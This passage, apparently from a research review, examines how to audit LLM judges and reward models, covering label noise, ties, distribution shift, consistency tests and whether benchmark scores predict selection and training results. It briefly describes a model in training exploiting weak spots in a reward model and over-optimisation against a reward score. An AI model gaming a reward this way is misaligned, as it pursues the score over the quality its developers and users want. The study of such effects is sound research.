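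Researchers have checked judges much less in languages with little training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers matching a search for LLM judges, but only 33 that used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. The survey reports inconsistent results in these papers and a tendency to trust the judges too much. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in four languages. The model's reliability score, which penalizes biases, differed by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili, a larger gap than in accuracy alone. The test used deliberately damaged answers, so the gap may differ on natural ones. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and the prompting method in each language before deployment.

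### The weakest category

A developer with results for several categories of prompts still has to combine them. Frick and colleagues compared ways of doing this for reward models used in training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of nine reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the resulting models' answers. They then put the reward models' scores in six categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, on a common scale. For nearly every measure, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. With accuracy as the measure, the correlation with the votes peaked at 0.80 near the low end of the category scores.

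Their explanation is that a model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. The evidence is thin. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96, and they found the peak by trying many ways of combining the same scores.

The explanation also applies less to best-of-n selection with a fixed model. There, a judge's weakness on coding prompts affects only the answers to coding prompts, so the average weighted by traffic is the right estimate of the overall gain. The weakest category is still worth measuring separately, because the developer may be able to switch the judge off for those prompts. In the medical example, returning a random candidate for medical requests would raise the overall gain from 3.6 to 3.8 points and spare those users the harm.

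### Unseen prompts from real users

Prompts from public test sets may be contaminated, meaning that the test material was in the judge's training data. The judge may then recognize a right answer that it could not have identified in a new question. Malik and colleagues raise the related problem that many tests of reward models borrow prompts from the benchmarks developers later use to measure the finished system. If the two sets of results agree, the shared prompts may be part of the reason.

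RewardBench 2 took about 70% of its prompts from then-unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot and agreed to share through the WildChat project. The researchers checked that the prompts didn't overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. The prompts aren't a random sample of what people ask, because the researchers selected them for quality and topic, cut an initial set of about 3,000 to 1,865, and added constraints to some. Ordinary traffic contains more vague, repetitive and badly written requests.

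Developers can also train on a public set, so its prompts may not be new to a judge. Frick and colleagues note that they can collect fresh prompts and votes from Chatbot Arena at any time. A company's private logs can also supply unseen prompts, provided the company keeps the audit prompts out of its judge's training data. Near-copies of the audit prompts must also be kept out, since one user may send the same request many times with small changes.

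### When the traffic changes

Even a perfect sample of prompts describes only the period it came from. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares groups of English prompts that WildChat users sent between April 2023 and May 2024. It uses MAUVE, a similarity measure on which values near 0 mean that two collections of text are very different. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo. On this evidence, opening a service in a new region may change its prompts more than several months of ordinary use.

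To see whether such changes matter, they trained small models on one group of prompts and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons with versions trained on prompts like those in the test. The experiment tested models that write answers, so it doesn't measure how much a judge's accuracy would fall. But a similar mismatch can harm reward models. When Malik and colleagues used a reward model to train another model, the results were significantly worse if the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data.

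When the proportions of known groups change but nothing else does, the auditor can reuse old labels with new weights. Suppose medical requests grow from 5% to 20% of traffic in the earlier example. The judge's overall gain then falls from 3.6 points to $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 4 = 2.4$ points. Reweighting cannot account for kinds of requests that were absent from the old sample, or for changes within a group.

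Detecting those requires fresh labels, which the auditor can collect by sending a small random share of prompts to human raters. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method that combines such labels with LLM judgments and lets the auditor check the results at any time without invalidating the error margins. The margins remained valid when the LLM judges were biased, when they shared most of their errors, and when they all failed together on about 8% of cases. They are valid because the cases people check are chosen at random, and better judges only reduce the number of human labels needed. Pooling a year of such labels gives an average for the whole year, so noticing a recent decline also requires a separate estimate for the latest weeks.

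## How to label candidates that are close in quality

An audit that matches deployment often contains candidates that are close in quality, and people disagree most about which of those is better. Critics can therefore object that the labels are least reliable on the pairs that make the audit realistic. If a judge scores badly on close pairs, either the judge or the labels may be wrong.

### How label errors lower measured accuracy

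Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability $a$, and the label names the worse answer with probability $e$. If their errors are independent, judge and label agree when both are right or both are wrong. The judge's measured accuracy is therefore

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If a judge's true accuracy is 75% and 20% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$. A perfect judge would score only 80%. Label errors also shrink every difference between judges by the factor $1-2e$, where $e$ is the label error rate. Judges with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score 68% and 62%, and an auditor testing them on separate samples would need more than three times as many pairs to tell them apart.

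Labels are usually noisier on close pairs, which exaggerates how much worse judges do there. A judge that is right 80% of the time on every kind of pair will score 77% on widely separated pairs if 5% of their labels are wrong, and 62% on close pairs if 30% are wrong.

An auditor can correct for this by estimating $e$ from a second set of votes. Two independent raters with the same error rate agree on a share $A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$ of pairs, so

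$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If raters agree 68% of the time, the implied label error is 20%. On MT-Bench, human raters agreed with one another 81% of the time, which implies an error of about 11%, so a perfect judge would score about 89%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and all scored between 79% and 85%. On JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is correct, the same judges scored between 65% and 96%. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so label noise explains only part of the difference in spread.

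The correction fails if the judge and the raters tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because both favour longer answers. With 75% true accuracy and 20% label error, measured accuracy can range from 55%, if the errors never coincide, to 95%, if every label error coincides with a judge error. Raters who share a bias also agree with one another more often, which makes the estimate of $e$ too low.

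### How often people agree about close answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence for same-model pools. It describes SAGE, a test with six answers to each of 650 questions. Six models of very different strength wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. Twenty graduate-level participants compared pairs of answers to 50 of the questions, and different people saw the two orders of each pair. A comparison took an average of 7.3 minutes in the easy version and 10.4 minutes in the hard one.

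Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts rank long reports from AI research systems, mostly about computer science. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one answer drew on personal memories. Ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later.

| Study | Agreement on wider gaps | Agreement on closer answers |
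|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 85.5% (six models) | 66.8% (one model) |
| Hwang and colleagues | 73.1% (two most distinct systems) | 55.3% (two closest systems) |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 73.9% (first choice "much better") | 58.6% (first choice "slightly better") |

For Feng and colleagues' participants, the formula gives a label error of about 8% in mixed-model pools and 21% in same-model pools. These figures are rough because verdicts could include ties and some conflicts may come from the order of presentation. The last row is based on only 75 repeated choices, so its difference could be due to chance. But the same people chose both times, so differences in taste between people can't explain the reversals.

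Much of the disagreement between experts is about whether the two candidates differ in quality at all. Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement if only one expert called it a tie. When they gave credit for these pairs, agreement rose from 55.0% to 82.9%. They describe this as half credit, but half credit could not have raised agreement above 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs.

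Low human agreement does not prove that an item is hard for the judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. An LLM judge scored much higher where people agreed, and the researchers concluded that disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty. But a judge that was equally accurate on every item would also have scored lower where people disagreed, because the labels there were noisier. Brocai and Becker know of no systematic study of how well disagreement tracks the gap in quality between candidates.

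A judge can seem to beat human agreement just by picking the answer most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$, but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 60% of the time. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, recommend grouping items by how much people agree, then comparing the judge with a held-out person within each group.

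*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared an LLM judge's scores with people's choices between two versions of a scientific figure that AI agents had rebuilt as editable slides. The judge matched 72.4% of clear human preferences, while annotators agreed with one another on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person assessed. But the 59.1% may include ties, and with ties included the judge's agreement was only 51–53%.

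The judge matched 87.0% of annotators' clear preferences when its two scores differed by at least 10 points out of 100, but only 46.7% when they differed by less than two points. In the closest pairs, the judge may have missed differences that people could see, since these annotators had all stated a preference. Fan and colleagues instead treat the smallest score differences as ties between equally good slides.

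### What each source of labels distorts

| Source | What the audit measures | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated human votes | Agreement with the raters' preferences | Random error, and tastes that most raters share |
| Automatic correctness checks | How often the judge picks a correct answer | All correct answers count as equal |
| A stronger model | Agreement with that model | The model's biases count as the truth |

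Repeated votes reduce random error, but they reduce it least when the answers are closest in quality. The table gives the chance that a majority of independent votes favors the worse answer.

| Error of a single vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

Nine votes are nearly enough to identify the better candidate in the first kind of pair, but they help little with the last kind. If 45% of votes go against the majority because people's tastes differ, more votes will measure that split more precisely, but there may be no better candidate to find.

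Numerical ratings record the size of the gap between candidates, which is needed to calculate recovery, but random errors in the ratings make recovery look too low. The candidate with the highest rating is often one that raters happened to overrate. If four candidates are equally good and their ratings have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest rating is on average about 5 points above the mean, even though a perfect judge could gain nothing by choosing among them. With two independent sets of ratings, an auditor can estimate an upper and a lower bound on the possible gain. On average, the highest rating within one set overstates the gain, while choosing the best candidate from one set and taking its rating from the other understates it.

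Raters also use scales differently. In a study of expert aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. If different people rate the candidates for one prompt, a generous rater can make a worse answer look better, so the same person should rate the whole pool. The experts' rankings also agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

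Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that raters share. Legal experts in *JudgmentBench* (2026) preferred the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, and about two-thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with length. Without the part associated with length, the figure would be about 56%. A good legal answer may need to be longer, so length is not necessarily a bias here, but we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the experts preferred answers for their content or their length.

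Raters need enough expertise and should not see the judge's verdicts. When experts disagreed with an LLM judge about whether a passage was relevant, Hwang and colleagues showed them the judge's verdict, often with its reasons. Experts assessing questions near their field adopted the judge's verdict more often than experts assessing questions they had written about their own research. An audit that shows raters the judge's verdicts could therefore overstate the judge's accuracy.

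Automatic checks do not depend on taste, and they suit tasks where only correctness matters. But if five of eight answers pass, the check cannot show whether the judge picked the clearest explanation or one that users will struggle to follow. An auditor who cares about clarity can run the check first and have people compare only the answers that pass. Checks can also be wrong, because programs do not reliably extract the final answer from a solution. Malik and colleagues reviewed every mathematics item by hand for this reason.

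A stronger model is the cheapest source of graded labels for open-ended answers, but agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three leading LLM judges score the work of 32 models. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of only 0.72. Sharing the structure of a scoring guide alone restored 62% of their total agreement. The researchers argue that the judges relied on shared surface features of the answers.

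In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic evaluators were much more likely than users to choose answers that drew on personal memories, even though the evaluators could read those memories too. If one of these evaluators had supplied the reference labels for an audit, another with the same preference would have looked accurate.

### What filtering removes

Many people who build test sets delete items with doubtful labels. Suppose half the pairs in a set are close in quality and the other half are widely separated. Two labelling models, whose errors are independent, each label about 95% of the widely separated pairs and 65% of the close pairs correctly. The builder keeps only the pairs on which the models agree.

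| Measure | One model's labels, all pairs | Pairs on which both models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of close pairs | 50% | 38% |
| Label error on close pairs | 35% | 22% |
| Label error on widely separated pairs | 5% | 0.3% |
| Label error overall | 20% | 9% |

Requiring the models to agree more than halves the label error overall, but it also makes the set easier, and many of the remaining close pairs still have wrong labels. If the models share biases, they agree on wrong labels more often, so the filter keeps more close pairs but removes fewer of their labeling errors. Song and colleagues found that judges scored high-quality outputs least consistently, so the filter may remove many of the comparisons between good answers that would arise when a strong model is deployed.

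Filtering by human annotators involves the same trade-off. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues kept only the preferences that two annotators confirmed, 71.2% of the total. The annotators removed cases in which both answers broke a rule but one broke it less badly, and cases in which the answer that followed the instructions better had worse style. Removing these cases makes sense for a test of instruction following, but a judge in a product must choose between such answers.

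*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a stricter filter. It started with 821 usable judgments and dropped ties and slight preferences, which left 291. On these, an LLM judge with no special training agreed with users 59.6% of the time, and the paper's own model agreed 72.8% of the time. Both figures cover only clear preferences, so an audit of selection would also need to measure agreement when users see a slight difference.

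*PADMÉ* (2026), a method for building tests for evaluators of AI agents, offers some evidence that filtering doesn't have to remove the hard cases. Its filter, made of two LLM judges, raised agreement on the labels without selecting pairs that people felt more certain about. Average confidence among the remaining pairs was 1.51 on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). But the comparison covers only 150 pairs, and people can be certain even when the difference is small.

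Auditors can reduce label noise without deleting pairs by collecting extra votes on those where the first labels conflict. They can then report accuracy separately for each level of agreement. If they do delete pairs, they should state how many and compare the judge's tie rate on the deleted and remaining pairs. A much higher tie rate among the deleted pairs suggests that the filter removed those that were close in quality.

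### True ties

Some pairs are close because neither answer is better. If raters must name a winner, the label is random, and every judge will average 50% on those pairs. A judge that picks the better answer in 90% of the other pairs would score only 78% on a set in which 30% of the pairs are true ties. Raters should therefore be able to answer "about the same".

One rater's tie is weak evidence that two answers are equally good. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Some of them were probably overlooking real differences. An even split among many raters is also ambiguous. The answers are probably equal if most raters say "about the same", but if half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the better choice depends on the user, and a tie label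 would hide that.

RewardBench 2's Ties questions, such as the one about rainbow colours, avoid this uncertainty because several answers are clearly correct. Their scoring combines two conditions. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S_i$ the reward model's score for answer $i$. Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the margin between the groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers:

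$$\min_{i \in C} S_i > \max_{j \in W} S_j, \qquad \min_{i \in C} S_i - \max_{j \in W} S_j > \max_{i \in C} S_i - \min_{i \in C} S_i$$

If "red", "green" and "blue" score 8.0, 7.8 and 7.5 and the wrong answer, "brown", scores 5.0, the model meets both conditions. If the three correct colours score 9.0, 6.0 and 5.5 and "brown" still scores 5.0, it meets only the first, because the gap between "red" and "blue" is far larger than the gap between "blue" and "brown". Skill at other tasks does not guarantee success on Ties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1% on the Focus domain, which tests whether a judge can spot off-topic answers, but 67.2% on Ties.

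Malik and colleagues want the margin to be larger than the spread so that training pushes a model more strongly towards correct answers than towards one favourite among them. Best-of-n selection is less demanding, because the user gets a correct answer in both examples. When the reference labels tie, an audit should count any of the tied candidates as a success, as the formula for top-1 accuracy does. A tie in the judge's own coarse scores isn't enough, because the candidates may still differ in quality.

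### How many human labels a model can replace

An auditor might have a model label thousands of pairs and people label a few hundred of them to correct the model's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what this can save. They consider a model whose outputs are right or wrong, a second model that marks them, and people who mark a random sample of the same outputs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human marks and the second model's marks, the best unbiased estimate is at most as precise as one based on

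$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many human marks. They then show that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the second model's marks are right no more often than the first model's outputs are. So the second model can at most halve the number of human marks needed, however many outputs it marks.

In an audit on pairs, a labelling model compares the same answers as the judge under evaluation and marks the judge's choices. If each is right on about 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs, and the labelling model is wrong in half of those cases. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.26, so an audit that needed 400 human labels would still need about 294.

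Dorner and colleagues found that model labels saved more than half of the human labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench only when leading models marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks helped, but savings stayed within the limit of half when the model being evaluated was stronger than the labelling model. Savings can be larger if the labelling model is much better than the judge. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the judge, it could in theory reduce the human labels needed to an eighth. Model labels can therefore save many human labels when auditing a small, cheap judge, but they save much less when the judge is itself a leading model. The same limit applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

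### Testing a judge without labels

SAGE needs no labels, because it tests only whether a judge contradicts itself. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

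These measures give an upper bound on accuracy. When two verdicts on a pair conflict, at least one is wrong, so a judge that gives conflicting verdicts on a share $c$ of pairs has an accuracy of at most $1 - c/2$.

| Judge | Conflicts, six models' answers | Conflicts, one model's answers | Highest possible accuracy, one model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 87% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% | 78% |
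| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 71% |

The second measure adds little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the one-model version, an average of 4.08 verdicts per question would have to change, and 3.75 of those changes come from resolving conflicts between orders.

A judge's true accuracy can be far below the ceiling, because a judge that ranks every pool backwards never contradicts itself. Consistency when a comparison is repeated with the answers in the same order is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts on a repeat test, with reliability above 0.95, but answers in one of the two positions won about 63% of Gemini's comparisons and 69% of Qwen's.

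Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between a judge's instability and its error rate against RewardBench 2's labels. The judges range from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a much weaker model is likely to be both less accurate and less consistent. The correlation therefore does not show that consistency can be used to pick the better of two strong judges or to check whether a new prompt improves accuracy. Having a judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair cut instability by 16%, but a judge can apply a bad criterion consistently.

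A full run of SAGE with an inexpensive model costs less than $7 and takes under an hour. Feng and colleagues estimate that human experts would need about $82,000 and 100 days to make the same comparisons. SAGE therefore works well as a first screen. A developer who needs a judge with 80% accuracy on one model's answers can use SAGE to reject a judge that gives contradictory verdicts on half of the pairs, then use human labels to test the remaining judges.

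## Whether audit scores predict results in use

Good labels make a score accurate for the audit set, but the score may not predict how the judge performs in use. All three views rely on the assumption that it does. To test this, researchers usually score many reward models on a benchmark, measure how well each one performs in use, and correlate the two sets of results. They probably choose reward models because an LLM judge costs much more to run on so many answers.

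### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 selection

Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, then used each one for best-of-n selection, picking one of 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat, and Tulu 3 8B SFT generated all the answers. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results of their picks. If both averages follow a normal distribution, the reward model with the higher benchmark score is also the better selector in about 84% of random pairs.

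RewardBench 2 scores predicted selection from one model's answers well, even though the benchmark has different prompts from the seven tests, mostly four candidates instead of 16, and answers from many models. This is strong evidence for the broad approach.

However, the 113 reward models vary widely in quality, and a developer usually chooses among good ones. Malik and colleagues publish separate results for 17 reward models they trained, three of them deliberately bad. Across all 17, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at about 0.9 with best-of-16 results. Without the three bad ones, the correlation falls to 0.65. The table gives the correlations for the remaining 14, calculated from the published scores.

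| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 |

Fourteen closely related reward models are too few to rank the benchmarks. The 95% interval for RewardBench 2 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The table also gives no evidence that benchmarks predict results better when they match the job more closely. PPE's checkable half is the closest match, with many answers from one model and two of the same tests, but PPE's human votes on different models' answers predicted the results equally well.

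Two of the 14 help explain why RewardBench 2 did worse. Their training data came only from the Skywork collection, which Malik and colleagues found particularly helpful for the Focus and Safety domains. Both score about 66 on RewardBench 2 but only 50 and 49 in best-of-16 selection, while four others score about 60 on the benchmark and 51 to 54 in selection. Focus and Safety make up a third of the benchmark score, but none of the seven tests measures either directly. A developer could avoid this kind of error by using only the domains that resemble the product's traffic.

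The choice of answering model also matters. When Malik and colleagues tried models stronger than Tulu 3 8B SFT, the reward models' results on the different tests no longer correlated with one another, so no single overall score could have predicted all of them. Most products today run on models much stronger than Tulu 3 8B SFT.

A correlation across judges shows which of two judges is likely to be better, but not how good either is. Recovery can differ greatly between sets, as it did between RewardBench 2 and PPE's mathematics questions in Landesberg's tests. A developer can use a general benchmark to choose between two judges, but needs data from the deployment to find out whether the better one is worth its cost.

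### Whether matching improves the prediction

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, directly tested whether candidates from the deployed model make an audit more predictive. They trained ten reward models from the same base, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the ground truth and measured the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations. For best-of-n selection, their measure of success is the same as recovery.

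Llama 3 8B wrote the answers for selection. The next table shows how well accuracy on five different test sets predicted the results.

| Source of the test answers | Rank correlation with best-of-n results |
|---|---|
| Original RewardBench answers (several models) | 0.75 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B (the model in use) | 0.64 |

The matched candidates gave the lowest correlation. This counts against the matched approach for choosing between judges, but the experiment's design favours general sets. The ten reward models differ only in how much noise their training data contained, so one that is better on one model's answers is probably better on another's. Real judges also make different kinds of errors. One may favour long answers and another may miss bugs, and such differences would make a judge's rank depend on the candidates.

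Matching the prompts to the task helped more. Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted best-of-n results in mathematics with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the other four categories. Accuracy on code prompts was also the best predictor of results on code. But for ordinary chat and safety prompts, the best predictor was accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard prompts. Rewording the prompts had little effect on the best-of-n predictions, and increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to five raised the correlation only from about 0.64 to 0.66.

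The pairs that best predicted results in best-of-n selection compared a middling answer with a poor one. For training, the most predictive pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the model further towards high-scoring answers. The selection result gives some support to testing on wider gaps, since the most predictive pairs did not come from the top answers.

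Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs for a mathematics test set. They wanted a cheap way to predict over-optimisation, which occurs when pushing a reward model's score higher no longer improves the answers or makes them worse. With $x$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, $f(x)$ as the true score and $g(x)$ as the reward model's score, they define the degree of over-optimisation as

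$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the largest divergence tested. A value of zero means that the two curves coincide. Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took over 500,000 model calls, because the reward model chose from up to 1,024 answers per problem. Across 14 reward models, the designs differed greatly in how much of the variation in $\gamma$ they explained ($r^2$):

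| Correct answer | Wrong answers | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Qwen1.5 7B | 0.68 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

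The first row uses the design of RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The human solutions average 219 tokens and GPT-4o's versions 407, so right and wrong answers differ in length and style as well as correctness. The remaining rows favour variety over a single source. But neither single-model design used the model whose answers the reward models later chose among, so this experiment doesn't test a matched audit.

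Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing a design only by how well it predicts $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for training results, while another exceeded 0.83 for training results.

Two papers compare specialised benchmarks with more general ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between best-of-n results and scores on its benchmark for adapting answers to individual users, compared with 0.09 for each of two alternatives. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models, and with so few models 0.26 is indistinguishable from zero. *PRMB* (2026) compares how well a benchmark of counselling dialogues and RewardBench 2 predict the results of best-of-16 selection. It measures those results by BERTScore, which automatically scores similarity to a reference text.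 The paper acknowledges that this does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

### A matched audit that predicts harm

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, offer better evidence that a matched audit can predict results. They used PPE's pools of 32 answers, with 13 reward models and five tasks, which makes 65 combinations. For each combination, they split the prompts in half and audited the reward model on one half:

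1. They took the four answers to each prompt that the reward model scored highest, and compared their average correctness with that of all 32.
2. If the top four were worse than average, they looked for a smaller pool size that gave better results.
3. They checked on the other half of the prompts whether the smaller pool helped.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

The top four were worse than average in six combinations, all in coding. With InternLM2-7B as the reward model, choosing from 32 programs lowered correctness by 17 percentage points compared with picking one at random. The loss with Nemotron-340B was about 8 points. Limiting the pool raised correctness on the held-out prompts by about 9 points on average across the six combinations. An average over all five tasks could easily have hidden these losses.

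A smaller pool clearly helped in nine of the 130 held-out tests. When each of these tests was paired with one where a smaller pool did not help, the audit of the top four gave a worse result for the test where it helped in 98.3% of pairs. Ordinary ranking accuracy on the same prompts did so in 97.2% of pairs, so the top-four audit added little to the prediction. The spread of the reward model's scores, which needs no labels, did worse than chance, at 35.5%.

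The experiment by Gui and colleagues shows that a matched audit can find harmful selection before users encounter it. But both halves came from the same tests and the same answering models, so it doesn't show how long an audit remains valid when traffic changes. They also didn't compare their audit with a general benchmark.

### From selection to training

Frick and colleagues were the first to link a reward-model benchmark to human votes on models trained with the reward models it scored. The earlier result about weak categories comes from the same experiment, which tested nine reward models. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model ranked highest became the preferred answer, and a randomly drawn answer from its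 ranking became the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models and three without DPO training.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers with human votes correlated at about 0.77 with the success of the model trained with it. How well the reward model ranked 20 existing models had almost no correlation with that success, and its RewardBench score correlated negatively. The first two results fit the earlier argument about averaging, since errors can cancel in a ranking of models, but in DPO each wrong choice between two answers becomes a wrong training example.

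This evidence has the same weakness as the result about weak categories. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for RewardBench to explain. The best and worst trained models were only 44 rating points apart, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though these differences were within the margin of error.

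A reward model can also perform differently when used for training than when used for selection. InternLM2-7B made very harmful choices in the coding test, but the model trained with it ranked third of nine in the votes. Visitors asked about more than coding, and DPO doesn't use only the top-scored answer.

Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of the 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. They then measured each trained model's average score on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 before this training.

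| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones, same lineage and prompts | 50–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 55–56 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on data with other prompts | 66–67 | 49–50 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6–42 | 21–50 | 38.0–56.4 |

Among the nine in the first row, a 19-point difference on RewardBench 2 had almost no effect on training. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best selectors, but the model trained with them improved little. They belong to a different lineage from Tulu, meaning that they share its original model but had different training. Malik and colleagues confirmed the gap in a second training setting but did not establish its cause.

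Across the 14 decent reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at about −0.7 with PPO results. Best-of-16 results correlate with PPO results at about −0.5, even though Tulu 3 8B SFT also wrote the candidates for that test. The reward model that scores best on a matched audit of selection can therefore be the wrong one for training. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of using the finished reward model.

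### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Such results may arise partly because training depends on the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers the current model is likely to write. If reward variance is low, these answers all get similar scores, and the model gets little indication of which way to change.

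They prove that the time needed to improve the average true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. A variance a thousand times smaller raises this lower limit tenfold. Accuracy does not appear in the expression, because a reward model can put all the answers in the right order while giving them nearly identical scores. A group of answers that all receive the same score, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from, is the extreme case.

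To test the theory, Pythia 2.8B was trained with several reward models, and the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, were treated as the true scores. All the scores were first put on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would otherwise raise the variance a hundredfold. One artificial reward model ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but with smaller differences between their scores.

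| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM with compressed differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across six reward models, the improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The artificial reward model makes accuracy look worse than it normally would, so the negative signs mean little. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

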